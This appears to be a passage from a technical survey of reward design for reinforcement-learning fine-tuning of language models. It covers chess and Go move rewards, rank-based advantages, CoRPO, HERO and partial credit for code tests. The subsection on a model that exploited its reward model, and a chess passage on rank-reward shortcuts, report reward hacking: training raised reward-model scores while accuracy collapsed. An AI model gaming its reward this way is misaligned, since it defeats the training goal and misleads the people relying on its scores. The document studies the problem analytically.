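| Rank reward | 90.3% | 12.7% | −9.8% |

The rank run used 10,000 training positions and the top-3 run drew on 56,000, so the comparison isn't equal. But a shorter run should have left the model closer to its starting point, whereas the rank run made it much worse.

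The rank run seems to have failed to optimise its own reward, perhaps because of unstable training or an error in the set-up. The test counts an illegal move as a win rate of zero, which is 100% below average, so the 9.7% of moves that were illegal account for almost all of the run's −9.8%. Its legal moves were therefore about average, no better than random choices. *ChessArena* suggests instead that learning the order of all the moves is unnecessary, and that the model may have exploited the reward without committing to the very best moves. This doesn't fit the win rates well, because a model that had learned to collect the rank reward with decent moves would have scored well above average.

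*ChessArena* also varied the weights in the top-3 reward. Training collapsed without the rewards for format and legality. It showed no clear improvement with weights of 0.2 for legality and 0.8 for a top move. Only the final weights of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 worked well. *ChessArena* attributes the collapse to a reward that was too sparse. Yet the model already chose a top-3 move 23.4% of the time with a list of legal moves and 13.3% of the time without one. At those rates, up to 88% or 68% of groups of eight would contain both successes and failures. The match rates may have been lower during training, which used a higher sampling temperature, but groups with identical rewards don't seem to fully explain the collapse. The legality reward probably helped by separating wrong but legal moves from illegal ones, since the top-3 reward alone scores both the same.

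Dionisopoulos and colleagues had more success scoring each move by its normalised rank, from 1 for the best legal move to 0 for the worst. They don't list the legal moves in the prompt, and they also train on related tasks, such as choosing the best of five given moves. In their best runs, the model chose the top moves more often and the worst ones less often after reinforcement learning.

One of the smaller experiments shows how a rank reward can rise while the legal moves get worse. A model trained only to predict moves raised its share of legal moves from 34% to 82%. The average rank of those legal moves fell from 0.63 to 0.52, barely above the 0.50 that random legal moves would score. If illegal moves get no reward, the average reward doubled, from about 0.21 to 0.43. The share of moves that the researchers class as trivial rose from 4% to 55%. Part of the fall in rank could come from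 harder positions, in which the model had previously failed to find any legal move.

Rank scoring makes this shortcut attractive because a random legal move earns, on average, half the maximum reward in any position. In a typical puzzle, where most moves are bad, it would earn much less under the expected score, and only about 0.1 under a top-3 rule with 30 legal moves. The rank reward doesn't always lead a model to take the shortcut. Dionisopoulos and colleagues first fine-tuned one model to predict the best move and then trained it on all the tasks. Its share of legal moves rose from 44% to 93%, and their average rank improved from 0.64 to 0.71. They did little tuning of the reward and didn't compare ranks with another rule, so ranks may have helped or merely done no harm.

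### Tiers in Go

Ma and colleagues compared their full reward for LoGos with three simpler ones: credit for KataGo's first choice only, equal credit for its top three, and tiers without the penalties for lost win rate and inaccurate estimates. The language model, already fine-tuned on Go data, improved under all four. It performed worse with the top-1 and top-3 rewards than with either tiered reward. It finished slightly higher with the full reward than with plain tiers, but Ma and colleagues found no significant difference.

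The benchmark's scoring favours models trained with the tiered reward. KataGo-Bench-1K, which Ma and colleagues created, contains 1,000 positions and counts an answer as correct if it is any of the candidate moves that KataGo listed. A model that always played the tenth-best candidate could score 100%. The tiered reward similarly gives every move in the top ten much more than a move outside it. The top-1 reward gives the second-best and the hundredth-best move the same score, so it does not train a model to prefer another candidate when it misses the best one.

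The benchmark is also lenient. A KataGo network that imitates beginners scores 67.4%, and one that imitates top amateurs and professionals scores 87.8%. The larger LoGos model (32 billion parameters) scores 88.6%. A better comparison of the rewards would measure how often each model plays KataGo's first choice and how much win rate its other moves lose. A model trained with the top-1 reward might play KataGo's first choice more often even if it scores lower on the benchmark.

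Comparing the full reward with plain tiers doesn't isolate the effect of smooth scoring either. Ma and colleagues removed the penalties by setting their coefficients to zero. In the printed formula, this also raises the reward for a move outside the top ten from 0.1 to 0.4, because the 0.1 is 0.4 minus both maximum penalties. A move ranked fourth to tenth earns 0.2 more than one outside the top ten with plain tiers, compared with about 0.23 to 0.5 more with the full reward. The full reward therefore puts more weight on the boundary that the benchmark measures, which could account for its slightly higher final score.

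The penalty for lost win rate also has little effect in decided games, where KataGo's win rates are close to 0% or 100% for every candidate. The ten moves may differ by a fraction of a percentage point, but the tiers still give them scores between 0.6 and 1. Their order may reflect noise in KataGo's search more than real differences in quality.

### Ranking answers within the group

A trainer can also rank the eight sampled answers against each other instead of ranking all the legal moves. Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *GOPO*, call this Group Ordinal Policy Optimization. It keeps GRPO's objective but replaces the advantage with

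$$A_i=2-(\rho_i-1)\,\frac{4}{G-1},$$

where $\rho_i$ is the answer's place in the group, from 1 for the highest reward to $G$ for the lowest. In a group of eight, the advantages run from +2 to −2 in equal steps of 0.57, however large or small the differences in reward.

Choi and colleagues designed the method for tasks such as summarising and chatting, where no program can check the answer. The reward comes from a model trained on human comparisons between pairs of answers. This training teaches the model which of two answers people prefer but gives it little reliable information about how much better the preferred answer is. *G3PO* (2026) gives the same reason for using ranks with these reward models.

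With Qwen3 models of three sizes, GOPO achieved higher rewards than GRPO during training and on held-out prompts. It also reached GRPO's final held-out reward in fewer steps. At that point, a language model judge preferred GOPO's answers to those of the final GRPO model 52% of the time, so the two were about equally good.

Some of this speed could come from larger updates. Choi and colleagues calculate that the random part of the squared gradient is larger under GOPO by a factor of $4(G+1)/(3(G-1))$, which is 1.71 for groups of eight, because GOPO's advantages are about 1.3 times as large as standard GRPO's. They also note that the model drifts from its starting point faster. A run of standard GRPO with all advantages multiplied by 1.3 would show how much of the benefit comes from the ranking.

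In chess, the method would produce identical updates from any two rewards that put the moves in the same order, such as the expected score and the rank among all legal moves. The trainer would therefore need to evaluate only the sampled moves. But chess groups often contain the same move several times, and the printed formula gives every answer a different place. If all eight answers chose the same move, standard GRPO would make no update, while this formula would assign advantages from +2 to −2. The trainer would have to give tied answers their average place. In the group of eight from the invented position, A would then get +2, each C +1.14, each D 0, each E −1.14 and F −2.

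The argument for ranks is weaker in chess than in summarising. The value network was trained on Stockfish's numerical evaluations, so a large gap between two of its scores usually means a real mistake, while the order of two nearly equal moves is often wrong. Ranking discards the size of the gaps and counts the order of nearly equal moves as much as any other difference in rank. A reward model trained on comparisons tends to be more reliable about the order of outputs than about the size of the gaps between their scores.

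### What each rule discards

The win-rate reward scores a draw the same as a loss. This matters most when a draw is the best available result. All the sensible moves then have almost no chance of winning, and a reckless move with a 2% chance can receive a large GRPO advantage once the rewards are divided by their standard deviation. Puzzles rarely test this. Only 2% of the 1,008 Lichess puzzles that *ChessArena* sampled had a goal other than mate or a better position. A weak model that plays whole games against a stronger opponent will often have to defend, but Hwang and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues compared their scoring rules only on puzzles.

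The expected score is the same for a guaranteed draw and an even chance of winning or losing. This is harmless when the aim is to maximize total points over many games.

Rank-based rewards ignore the size of a mistake. With 30 legal moves, the second-best move always gets 0.97, whether it is almost as good as the best move or throws away a won game. This problem is worst in puzzles, where the solution is much better than the other moves. In a quiet position with five almost equal moves, ranks exaggerate the small differences between them. However, ranks have the same range in every position, which prevents a few positions with large gaps between moves from dominating training. Standard GRPO already achieves much of this by dividing by the standard deviation, so ranks would help more with a variant that omits this step, such as Dr. GRPO, which Dionisopoulos and colleagues use.

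Top-3 credit suits quiet positions better than puzzles, where it can give full credit to two moves that miss the win. Tiered rewards reduce this problem by giving the best move a higher reward, but the LoGos reward still gives at least 0.5 to any second- or third-best move, even one that loses the game. A trainer with reliable scores who wants the model to find the one winning move has little reason to replace the expected score with either rule. Both rules are more useful when the evaluator can identify a few good moves but has no trustworthy scores for the rest, as with KataGo's lists of ten candidates.

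## Experiments with imperfect graded scores in mathematics and code

Mathematics and programming have no equivalent of Stockfish that can reliably measure how good a wrong solution is. People training models who want a graded score instead use a reward model that predicts which of two answers is better, a language model as a judge, or the fraction of tests that a program passes.

When the chess network ranks two moves in the wrong order, the moves are often almost equally good. A reward model can make a more serious mistake by scoring a wrong answer above a right one. *Hybrid Reinforcement*, a study from Meta, measured how often this happens in mathematics by comparing a reward model's scores with an automatic checker's verdicts on the answers from one step of a training run. Averaged over problems, a right answer outscored a wrong one 79% of the time. The median was 92%, but for about one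 problem in seven the reward model did roughly as well as chance.

The reward model also made many mistakes on 250 problems whose answers are hard to check automatically. With a lenient cutoff, it accepted 91.7% of the right answers and 46.4% of the wrong ones. A strict cutoff lowered these figures to 62.4% and 18.1%.

### Reinforcing the best of several failures

GRPO reinforces any answer that scores above its group's average, so it can reinforce a mediocre chess move when no answer in the group contains the solution. Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *CoRPO* that training should never reinforce a failed answer, and they change the baseline to prevent this.

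They trained Qwen3-8B to judge solutions that the same model had written before this training. Each prompt contains a question and two solutions, usually one right and one wrong, and the model rates each solution −2, −1, 1 or 2. If $d$ is the rating of the right solution minus that of the wrong one, the reward is

$$r=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } d \ge 3\\ 0.5 & \text{if } d = 1 \text{ or } 2\\ -1 & \text{if } -2\le d\le 0\\ -2 & \text{if } d\le -3.\end{cases}$$

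In one example, the model rated a correct program −1 and an incorrect one 1. The difference was −2, so the reward was −1. The group's mean reward was −1.125, so this wrong verdict had an advantage of +0.125 before division by the standard deviation. In a representative batch from early in training, 18% of the answers were failures with a positive advantage.

If all eight answers in a group are wrong, with seven scored −1 and one scored −2, the mean score is −1.125. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation would give each of the seven an advantage of +0.38 and the eighth −2.65, so GRPO would reinforce seven wrong answers.

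CoRPO (Correctness-Relative Policy Optimization) replaces the group's mean with

$$b=\max(R_{\min},\ \bar r),$$

where $\bar r$ is the mean and $R_{\min}$ is the lowest reward that counts as correct, here 0. In the example, the baseline becomes 0 and the wrong verdict gets an advantage of −1. Once a group's mean rises above 0, the method is the same as GRPO.

Garg and colleagues trained one pair of models on code and another on mathematics, and tested each model in both subjects. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts, averaged over 16 attempts per question:

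| Trained on | Tested on | GRPO | CoRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Code | 67.1 | 65.5 |
| Code | Mathematics | 60.2 | 61.7 |
| Mathematics | Mathematics | 63.0 | 61.5 |
| Mathematics | Code | 47.0 | 47.2 |

CoRPO did worse in the subject it was trained on and slightly better in the other. Garg and colleagues interpret this as better generalisation, but the test sets contain only 196 code questions and 157 mathematics questions. A 1.5-point difference in mathematics amounts to two or three questions, and the fourth comparison is practically a tie. The table gives no margins of error.

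### Whether a failure should ever gain

The sign of an answer's advantage doesn't determine whether the answer becomes more likely on average, because training also changes the probabilities of the other answers. This weakens the premise that a failure should never have a positive advantage.

Suppose a model gives a mildly wrong answer (reward −1) 70% of the time, a badly wrong one (−2) 25% of the time and the right one (+1) 5% of the time. Its average reward is −1.15. A group's mean will almost never exceed 0, so CoRPO's baseline is effectively the constant 0, and a constant baseline doesn't change the average update. In the simplified model with a separate logit for each answer, the logits change at these rates, under either a zero baseline or the true average reward:

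- the mildly wrong answer: $0.70\times(-1+1.15)=+0.105$
- the badly wrong answer: $0.25\times(-2+1.15)=-0.213$
- the right answer: $0.05\times(1+1.15)=+0.108$

The mildly wrong answer gains probability almost as fast as the right one, even though CoRPO gives it a negative advantage every time the model samples it. This happens because training suppresses the badly wrong answer twice as strongly, and some of the probability that answer loses goes to the mildly wrong one. If the rewards are accurate, this is correct behaviour for a method that maximises expected reward, since a reward of −1 is better than −2.

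Within an individual group, GRPO leaves the logits of unsampled answers unchanged. With CoRPO's baseline, a group of failures has only negative advantages, so each unsampled answer's logit rises in proportion to its probability. This shifts the model away from the answers it just sampled, which may help it explore. CoRPO also gives a rare success a smaller advantage. In a group with one answer scored 1 and seven scored −1, the successful answer gets an advantage of +1 instead of GRPO's +1.75, before division by the standard deviation.

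Garg and colleagues' own argument is about small groups. The mean reward of eight answers falls below the model's true average about half the time, which makes all the advantages in that group too high. These errors cancel over many groups, but the paper argues that advantages that are too high do more harm than ones that are too low, because they make the model converge early on answers it already tends to give. To show that CoRPO reduces the problem, Garg and colleagues sampled 128 answers for each of 80 tasks and repeatedly drew groups of eight. CoRPO eliminated the excessive advantages on medium and hard tasks. For hard tasks this follows from the definition, because a baseline that never goes below the threshold can't be too low when the true average is below the threshold. The baseline can still be much too high, which makes the updates noisier.

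The threshold makes most sense when the scores of failed answers carry little information. A wrong verdict with a reward of −1 isn't necessarily closer to being correct than one with −2, because the model may only have been less confident in it. Garg and colleagues also tried ratings from 0 to 10, but CoRPO's accuracy on code was then 37%, compared with 56% for the four-level scale.

### Keeping a reward model within limits

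*Hybrid Reinforcement* takes nearly the opposite approach and grades wrong answers on purpose. Its method, HERO (Hybrid Ensemble Reward Optimization), first uses a checker to divide a group into right and wrong answers. It then rescales the reward model's scores $s$ separately within each set:

$$u=\frac{s-\min s}{\max s-\min s},\qquad \hat r=\begin{cases}-\alpha+2\alpha u & \text{if the checker rejects the answer}\\ 1-\beta+2\beta u & \text{if it accepts the answer.}\end{cases}$$

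With $\alpha=\beta=0.05$, rejected answers score between −0.05 and 0.05 and accepted ones between 0.95 and 1.05, so the reward model can never make a rejected answer score higher than an accepted one.

HERO also gives more weight to problems on which the reward model's scores vary widely. If $\sigma$ is their standard deviation for one problem and $\bar\sigma$ its running average, the weight is

$$w=w_{\min}+\frac{w_{\max}-w_{\min}}{1+e^{-k(\sigma-\bar\sigma)}}.$$

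The experiments used weights between 0.4 and 3, with $k=6$. As described, the method multiplies the rewards by the weight $w$, but all the answers in a group share the same $w$, so standard GRPO would cancel it when dividing by the standard deviation. Since the weighting improved the results, the training code probably applied $w$ to the advantages or left out the division.

The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base on 2,000 of its own correct answers and then trained it with GRPO on 2,000 mathematics problems. Some runs used problems with answers that the checker handles well ("easy" in the table), some used problems it handles badly ("hard"), and some used a mixture. The numbers are average accuracies in percent:

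| Training problems | Test problems | Reward model only | Checker only | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to check | Easy to check | 56.4 | 58.3 | 62.0 |
| Easy to check | Hard to check | 54.6 | 57.1 | 66.3 |
| Hard to check | Easy to check | 55.1 | 47.4 | 56.8 |
| Hard to check | Hard to check | 53.7 | 54.2 | 56.5 |
| Mixed | Easy to check | 55.1 | 56.1 | 58.8 |
| Mixed | Hard to check | 54.0 | 58.9 | 64.1 |

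Before reinforcement learning, the model scored 48.2% on the easy-to-check tests and 47.1% on the others. HERO did best in every row. The checker's sparse reward beat the reward model in five of the six rows. But when the checker often rejected correct answers during training, its reward left the model slightly worse on the easy-to-check tests than it was before reinforcement learning. The reward model's two entries of 55.1 come from identical scores on all four benchmarks, so one of them may be a copying error.

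Simply adding the two rewards worked less well. Accuracy on the easy-to-check tests was between 55.9% and 58.7% across three weightings, so limiting the reward model's scores seems to matter. Using a reward model about ten times larger made little difference, with 62.8% accuracy on the same tests.

In one ablation, HERO graded only the wrong answers, and the model reached 61.4% on the easy-to-check tests and 68.4% on the 250 hard-to-check problems described earlier. The comparison run, which apparently graded only the right answers, reached 59.4% and 62.2%. Most of the benefit therefore came from distinguishing among failures. In groups without a right answer, this means reinforcing the failures with above-average scores, so the result is evidence against CoRPO's premise. Some of these "failures" may have been correct answers that the checker missed, but this probably explains only part of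 the gain, because the ablation used training problems that the checker handles well.

HERO's narrow limits on reward-model scores also reduce the reward model's influence less than they seem to. If the checker rejects every answer in a group, the rewards differ only because of the reward model. Standard GRPO then divides by the standard deviation of those rewards, which cancels $\alpha$ just as it cancels the size of a format bonus. The reward model therefore has little influence in groups with both right and wrong answers, but it alone determines the advantages when the checker accepts or rejects the whole group.

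In *Learning from Failures*, Ren, Lou and colleagues (2026) distinguish among failures without a grader. They object that a binary reward gives a small slip at the end of a solution the same score as a fundamental error. Their method shows the model its own wrong answer, samples eight corrections and rewards those that a checker accepts. A near miss should be easier to correct, so it should lead to accepted corrections more often. With this method, Qwen3-4B averaged 64.4% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 59.8% for GRPO with eight answers per problem and 61.1% with sixteen. The comparison with sixteen answers is fairer, because generating corrections also takes computation.

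### A language model that exploited its reward model

*Hybrid Reinforcement* also reports a run on hard-to-check problems that used only the reward model, without a checker. The average score rose from below 5 to above 30 within 100 training steps, and passed 40 by step 150. But accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, fell from about 75% at step 50 to below 20% at step 100 and to almost zero at step 150. The language model had learned to produce wrong answers that the reward model scored highly.

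With a mixture of problems, accuracy reached about 80% before collapsing in the same way. With only easy-to-check problems, it rose to about 80% and stayed there. The reward model was trained on problems with checkable answers, so its scores were probably less reliable on the others. The 55.1% in the table for reward-model training on hard-to-check problems includes 79.6% on MATH500, so it must come from before a collapse or a different run.

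### Credit for passing some of the tests

In programming, the usual sparse reward is 1 if a program passes every test and 0 otherwise. The obvious dense reward is the fraction of tests it passes. This score needs no learned grader, and a program that passes everything always gets the highest reward. Even so, experiments disagree about whether it helps:

| Study | Model | Test | All or nothing | Proportional credit |
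|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | LiveCodeBench and LeetCode | 40.6 | 40.9 |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | LiveCodeBench and LeetCode | 46.4 | 44.2 |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | LiveCodeBench and LeetCode | 22.9 | 22.8 |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | Codeforces | 31.6 | 29.4 |
| Fu and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-2507 | LiveCodeBench v5 | 64.2 | 68.2 |

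The most careful comparison is by Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*. They trained on 3,521 problems with 16 programs per problem, changed only the reward, and tested on 403 other problems. With the DeepSeek model, the pass-rate reward sped up early learning, but the binary reward caught up. When given 16 attempts at each test problem, all three models scored 1.7 to 2.3 percentage points higher if they had been trained with the binary reward.

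Li and colleagues then examined groups in which no program passed every test. For 392 such problems, they calculated a small GRPO update using the pass-rate reward and measured how it changed the probability of a correct solution written by DeepSeek-R1. The probability barely changed. The binary reward gives zero update in these groups, so this result explains why partial credit didn't help, but not why it sometimes did harm.

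One cause is that the pass rate can be a poor guide to how close a program is to being correct. In one problem, a program must replace each number in a grid with the product of all the others, modulo 12345. A brute-force program that divided one enormous product passed 84% of the tests before running out of time. Another program used a better approach and would have been easier to fix, but it had a bug and passed fewer tests.

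Li and colleagues asked DeepSeek-R1 to label failed programs as close to the correct solution or on the wrong track. In 57% of the 392 groups, GRPO reinforced at least one program on the wrong track while suppressing one that was close. The labels depend on a single reference solution, so a program that uses a different algorithm is counted as on the wrong track even if it could have led to another correct program.

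Partial credit can also weaken the signal in groups that do contain a correct program. Suppose one of eight programs passes every test, four pass 90% of the tests and three pass none. With the binary reward, the correct program gets an advantage of +2.65 and the other seven get −0.38. With the pass rate as the reward, the correct program gets +0.95 and the four that pass 90% get +0.73, so the update favors the correct program only slightly over those four.

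*Beyond Binary* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to easy tests. For over half the problems in its dataset, Qwen3-8B passed more than 90% of the tests at least 80% of the time before training. A test that every program in a group passes cancels out when GRPO subtracts the mean. But tests that most programs pass can dominate the reward because there are so many of them, while a program that passes a rare hard test gains little.

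Wang and colleagues' method, VeRPO, gives less weight to easy tests and to clusters of tests with similar pass rates, and adds a separate reward for passing every test. It reached 40.4% on Codeforces problems, compared with 31.6% for GRPO with the binary reward. Partial credit accounts for only part of this gain. VeRPO also leaves out the division by the standard deviation, and it still scored 34.7% when they removed only the partial credit. Combining the full-pass reward with the unweighted pass rate gave 35.8%, about one point more than with no partial credit. Most of the benefit of partial credit therefore depended on how they weighted the tests.

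Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RefineRL*, found a clear advantage for graded rewards. They trained Qwen3-4B-2507 to write programs and to improve its earlier attempts. Their reward is

$$r=\left(\frac{k}{n}\right)^2,$$

where $n$ is the number of tests and $k$ is the number the program passes before its first failure. A program that fails halfway through earns 0.25, and one that fails only the last of ten tests earns 0.81. On LiveCodeBench v5, the model scored 62.7% before training, 64.2% after training with the binary reward, 68.2% with a linear reward and 70.4% with the squared one. The order was the same on a second set of problems.

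The difficulty of the training problems could explain much of the disagreement. In Li and colleagues' main comparison, the DeepSeek model could solve about 77% of the training problems at least once after training with either reward, so there were many successes for the binary reward to reinforce. Fu and colleagues added many prompts containing programs that had already failed, which probably made successes rarer.

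In one extreme case, a model needed partial credit to start learning and the binary reward to learn to solve problems completely. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, invented a small programming language for sorting coloured tapes, based on an old puzzle game. Their 4-billion-parameter Qwen model solved none of the test problems in 128 attempts each, and the binary reward alone taught it nothing. Using the pass rate, the share of tests passed, as the reward increased that share, but it levelled off after about 100 steps with almost no complete solutions. After they switched from the pass rate to the binary reward, the model still solved less than 1% of problems for about 450 steps, then its success rate rose abruptly to nearly 100%.

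The pass-rate phase probably helped by raising the chance of a complete solution from practically zero to a low level. Each step used 768 programs, so even a 0.1% success rate would produce at least one correct program in about half the steps. Li and colleagues tried the same switch after 256 of 768 steps and found no clear benefit, which would make sense if their model could already solve many problems.

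### The cost of a graded score

Even an accurate graded score can improve training too little to justify the computation it requires. In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied rewards for separate parts of a solution, which are dense in the older sense. They cut each mathematics solution at five points and had the model complete it four times from each cut. The fraction of correct completions estimates how likely the solution is to succeed from that point, and the reward for each part is the change in this estimate from the start of the part to its end.

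After the same number of updates, Qwen2.5-1.5B was 1.5 percentage points more accurate with this reward than with the ordinary binary one. But the extra completions made up 91% of the generated text. With the same number of generated tokens, the binary reward allowed 584 updates instead of 50 and finished 14.3 points ahead. With equal training time, it finished 7.8 points ahead. Using one completion per cut instead of four reduced the binary reward's lead at equal training time to 2.2 points.

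*Physics-R1* (2026) recommends a binary reward for a different reason. If a trainer adds graded terms that vary independently of correctness, the standard deviation grows and the advantage of correct answers shrinks. For a model that is right with probability $p$, the advantage becomes approximately

$$\frac{1-p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)+\Delta^2/12}},$$

where $\Delta$ is the range of the added terms. With the paper's value of 0.45, the loss is only about 3% at $p=0.5$ and 8% at $p=0.1$. This is a minor disadvantage compared with having no signal at all in a group of failures.

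### Which of these results apply to chess

The collapse under a reward model is unlikely to occur in the same form in chess. A reward model scores the whole answer, so a language model can search an enormous range of texts for one that scores too highly. The value network evaluates only the position and one of about 30 legal moves, so in a fixed puzzle its errors can at worst teach the model an overrated move. Computation isn't a serious obstacle either, because the network scores a move without generating any text.

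Partial credit makes sense for some chess goals but not others. If the goal is to score well in games, a drawing move deserves partial credit because a draw is worth half a point. If the goal is to solve puzzles where only a win counts, a drawing move is a failure, just as a program that passes 90% of its tests may be useless. Learning to play the drawing move may bring the model no closer to finding the winning one.

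Fu and colleagues' squared reward would help with this only after the model finds the solution. In the earlier chess group that contains the solution, squaring the scores lowers the advantage of the move worth 0.50 from +0.49 to +0.15. In the group without the solution, squaring raises the same move's advantage from +1.37 to +1.49.

CoRPO's threshold would need adjusting for each position. A fixed threshold of 0.9 would suit a puzzle with a winning move, but if the best available result is a draw, even the best move would get a negative advantage. A trainer with an accurate evaluator could set the threshold just below the best move's score. Training would then lower the probability of every inferior move the model sampled, but it would raise the probability of some bad unsampled moves as well as the solution.

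Switching from graded to binary rewards is the easiest of these ideas to transfer. Hwang and colleagues' dense-trained models already solve 25–30% of their test puzzles, so most groups of eight should contain some successes. Further training with the sparse reward would no longer reinforce mediocre moves.

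## Studies of what the model knew before training

Hwang and colleagues attribute the 25–30% plateau in puzzle accuracy more to the language models than to the reward. A specialised chess model rated 1800 solves 66.5% of the same kind of puzzles. The researchers argue that pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text, includes too little chess, and that reinforcement learning can't make up for this. If they are right, a dense reward can help a model use what it learned in pretraining but can't raise its maximum accuracy very far.

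### Two tests of chess knowledge

Hwang and colleagues tested their three base models and the instruction-tuned versions of the same models. In one test, the model read a position in FEN and between one and five legal moves, and had to write the resulting position. All six models scored 0.0%. The other test used a dataset called MATE, in which each item has a position and two candidate moves, and the model must choose the better one:

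| Model | Base version | Instruction-tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 35.8% | 53.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42.7% | 52.0% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 12.7% | 52.4% |

Guessing would score 50%, so the instruction-tuned models did hardly better than chance. The base models did worse than chance, probably because many of their answers were unreadable. If half of their readable answers were right, then about 72% and 85% of the two Qwen models' answers were readable, compared with only 25% of Llama's. Qwen2.5-7B scored highest of the three base models and was the only one to learn from the sparse reward, so its success may be due as much to following instructions as to knowing chess.

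The board test is strict. An ordinary move changes two squares, so a model that copied the original position would get 62 of the 64 squares right after one move and still score zero. Notation is probably not the main problem. Dionisopoulos and colleagues gave an untrained Qwen2.5 model positions in FEN and as a grid of characters, and it scored similarly on their chess tasks with both formats.

Zhang and colleagues cite another finding from the original study, that listing the legal moves in the prompt is important for learning. Dionisopoulos and colleagues found that without a list, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct chose a legal move only 8% of the time, which helps explain why. At that rate, about half of all groups of eight would contain no legal move. A value network has no meaningful score for an illegal move, so in those groups the dense reward would be as uninformative as the sparse one.

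These tests show that the models knew little chess, but not that this caused the plateau. All six models scored zero on the board test, including the one that later learned from the sparse reward, so the test doesn't explain why some runs succeeded and others failed. The models also later solved 25–30% of puzzles with the dense reward despite starting from zero. The published scores all come from models without chess training, so we don't know whether board tracking improved with puzzle accuracy. To establish a cause, an experiment would have to change what a model knows and keep the rest of the training the same.

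Hwang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B on about 1,000 reasoning traces written by OpenAI's o3 model, then applied GRPO with the dense reward. The traces compared candidate chess moves and explained tactics. The models wrote more thorough analyses, but their accuracy levelled off at a similar point, and Llama did worse than without the traces. The researchers took this as a sign that the models lacked chess knowledge rather than reasoning skill.

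A thousand examples may have been too few to teach either. When Tang and colleagues fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on puzzles with explanations, first-move accuracy was 20.1% with 8,000 puzzles, 29.7% with 16,000 and 40.9% with 39,000.

### A much larger cold start in Go

Ma and colleagues gave their Go model, LoGos, far more knowledge before reinforcement learning. They sampled over 10 million positions from games by professionals and top amateurs and had KataGo analyse them. A program then turned each analysis into text listing the player to move, several candidate moves with their likely continuations, and finally the best move and its win rate. The researchers mixed this data with 100,000 Go commentaries and with worked reasoning in mathematics, programming and other subjects.

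The Qwen2.5 base models that Ma and colleagues started from scored about 1.5% on the Go benchmark. After the cold start they scored between 60% and 70%, and GRPO raised this to 88.1% for the 7-billion-parameter model and 88.6% for the 32-billion one. The researchers also applied GRPO directly to four models without Go fine-tuning. These improved but never reached the 67.4% scored by the KataGo network that imitates beginners. Two of the four had already learned long-form reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, but they levelled off lower than the two ordinary instruction-tuned models, so general reasoning practice did not make up for a lack of Go knowledge.

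The LoGos experiment is much stronger evidence than the chess diagnostics because the researchers changed the models' knowledge and the results changed substantially. But it doesn't fully test whether a dense reward could have compensated for missing knowledge. The LoGos reward gives the same score to every move outside KataGo's top ten, and a Go position has about 250 legal moves. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct chose one of KataGo's candidates only 8% of the time, so for this model the tiered reward was almost sparse. The model might have improved more with a reward that also distinguished the eleventh-best move from the hundredth.

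The content of the cold-start data also mattered. When Ma and colleagues replaced the analyses with the next move alone, the 7-billion-parameter model stayed below 50% even after GRPO. A model trained on the Go data for two passes began reinforcement learning with a higher score than one trained for a single pass, but finished with a lower score.

Ma and colleagues also tested a fix for the board-tracking problem. LoGos normally reads a game as a list of moves, and its accuracy fell as games got longer. When they added a 19×19 grid of the current stones to the prompt and repeated both training stages, accuracy stayed high even after more than 200 moves. The difficulty of reconstructing the board had limited the model's accuracy, and changing the prompt removed most of that difficulty.

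### Different fine-tuning data, the same reward

Dionisopoulos and colleagues compared several kinds of chess knowledge using the same reward. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on different datasets of 15 million tokens each, then trained each version with Dr. GRPO on about 8,000 prompts. The larger runs at the bottom of the table used 60 or 120 million tokens of mixed data and about 16,000 prompts. Each cell shows the result before and after reinforcement learning. The average rank covers only legal moves and runs from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best.

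| Fine-tuning data | Legal moves | Average rank | Reasoning quality (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good answers sampled from a larger model | 37% → 73% | 0.63 → 0.60 | 4.4 → 3.9 |
| Factual questions about the board | 44% → 72% | 0.59 → 0.54 | 4.2 → 3.9 |
| A search through variations, in words | 40% → 67% | 0.61 → 0.53 | 4.4 → 2.3 |
| Best move only | 44% → 93% | 0.64 → 0.71 | 4.6 → 2.1 |
| Best line of four to six moves | 48% → 85% | 0.62 → 0.63 | 4.2 → 2.4 |
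| Larger run, mostly best moves | 55% → 98% | 0.62 → 0.82 | 5.0 → 2.2 |
| Larger run, mostly best lines | 52% → 93% | 0.60 → 0.75 | 4.9 → 5.1 |
| Larger run, both mixtures in turn | 54% → 98% | 0.58 → 0.83 | 5.1 → 4.8 |

Before reinforcement learning, all the versions chose legal moves of similar quality, with average ranks between 0.58 and 0.64. Afterwards, the averages ranged from 0.53 to 0.83. The fine-tuning data clearly affected how much the model could gain from the reward, even where it had made little difference to the model's moves before that training. The larger runs also had twice as many prompts for reinforcement learning, so their lead doesn't come from the data alone. But the five smaller runs in the table had equal budgets, and their final ranks still differed by up to 0.18.

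The factual questions covered, for example, whether a move was legal or how many moves a piece had. This is close to the basic knowledge that Hwang and colleagues found missing, yet training on these questions produced one of the weaker results. Training on best moves worked better, perhaps because choosing a good move requires much of the same knowledge and more. The verbal search data had a different weakness, which was that much of the text consisted of stock phrases from which a model learns little chess. After a small model trained on this data, 71% of the tokens in new examples were almost perfectly predictable, compared with 29% for best moves and 24% for best lines.

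The success of training on best moves alone in chess seems to contradict the result in Go, where moves alone made a poor cold start. The difference may come from how the researchers matched the datasets. Dionisopoulos and colleagues gave every chess dataset the same number of tokens, and a move takes only about four, so the best-move data covered a huge number of positions. Ma and colleagues apparently kept the Go positions the same and removed the analysis, which left far less to learn from. The Go analyses also contained continuations of several moves, much like the best-line data in chess.

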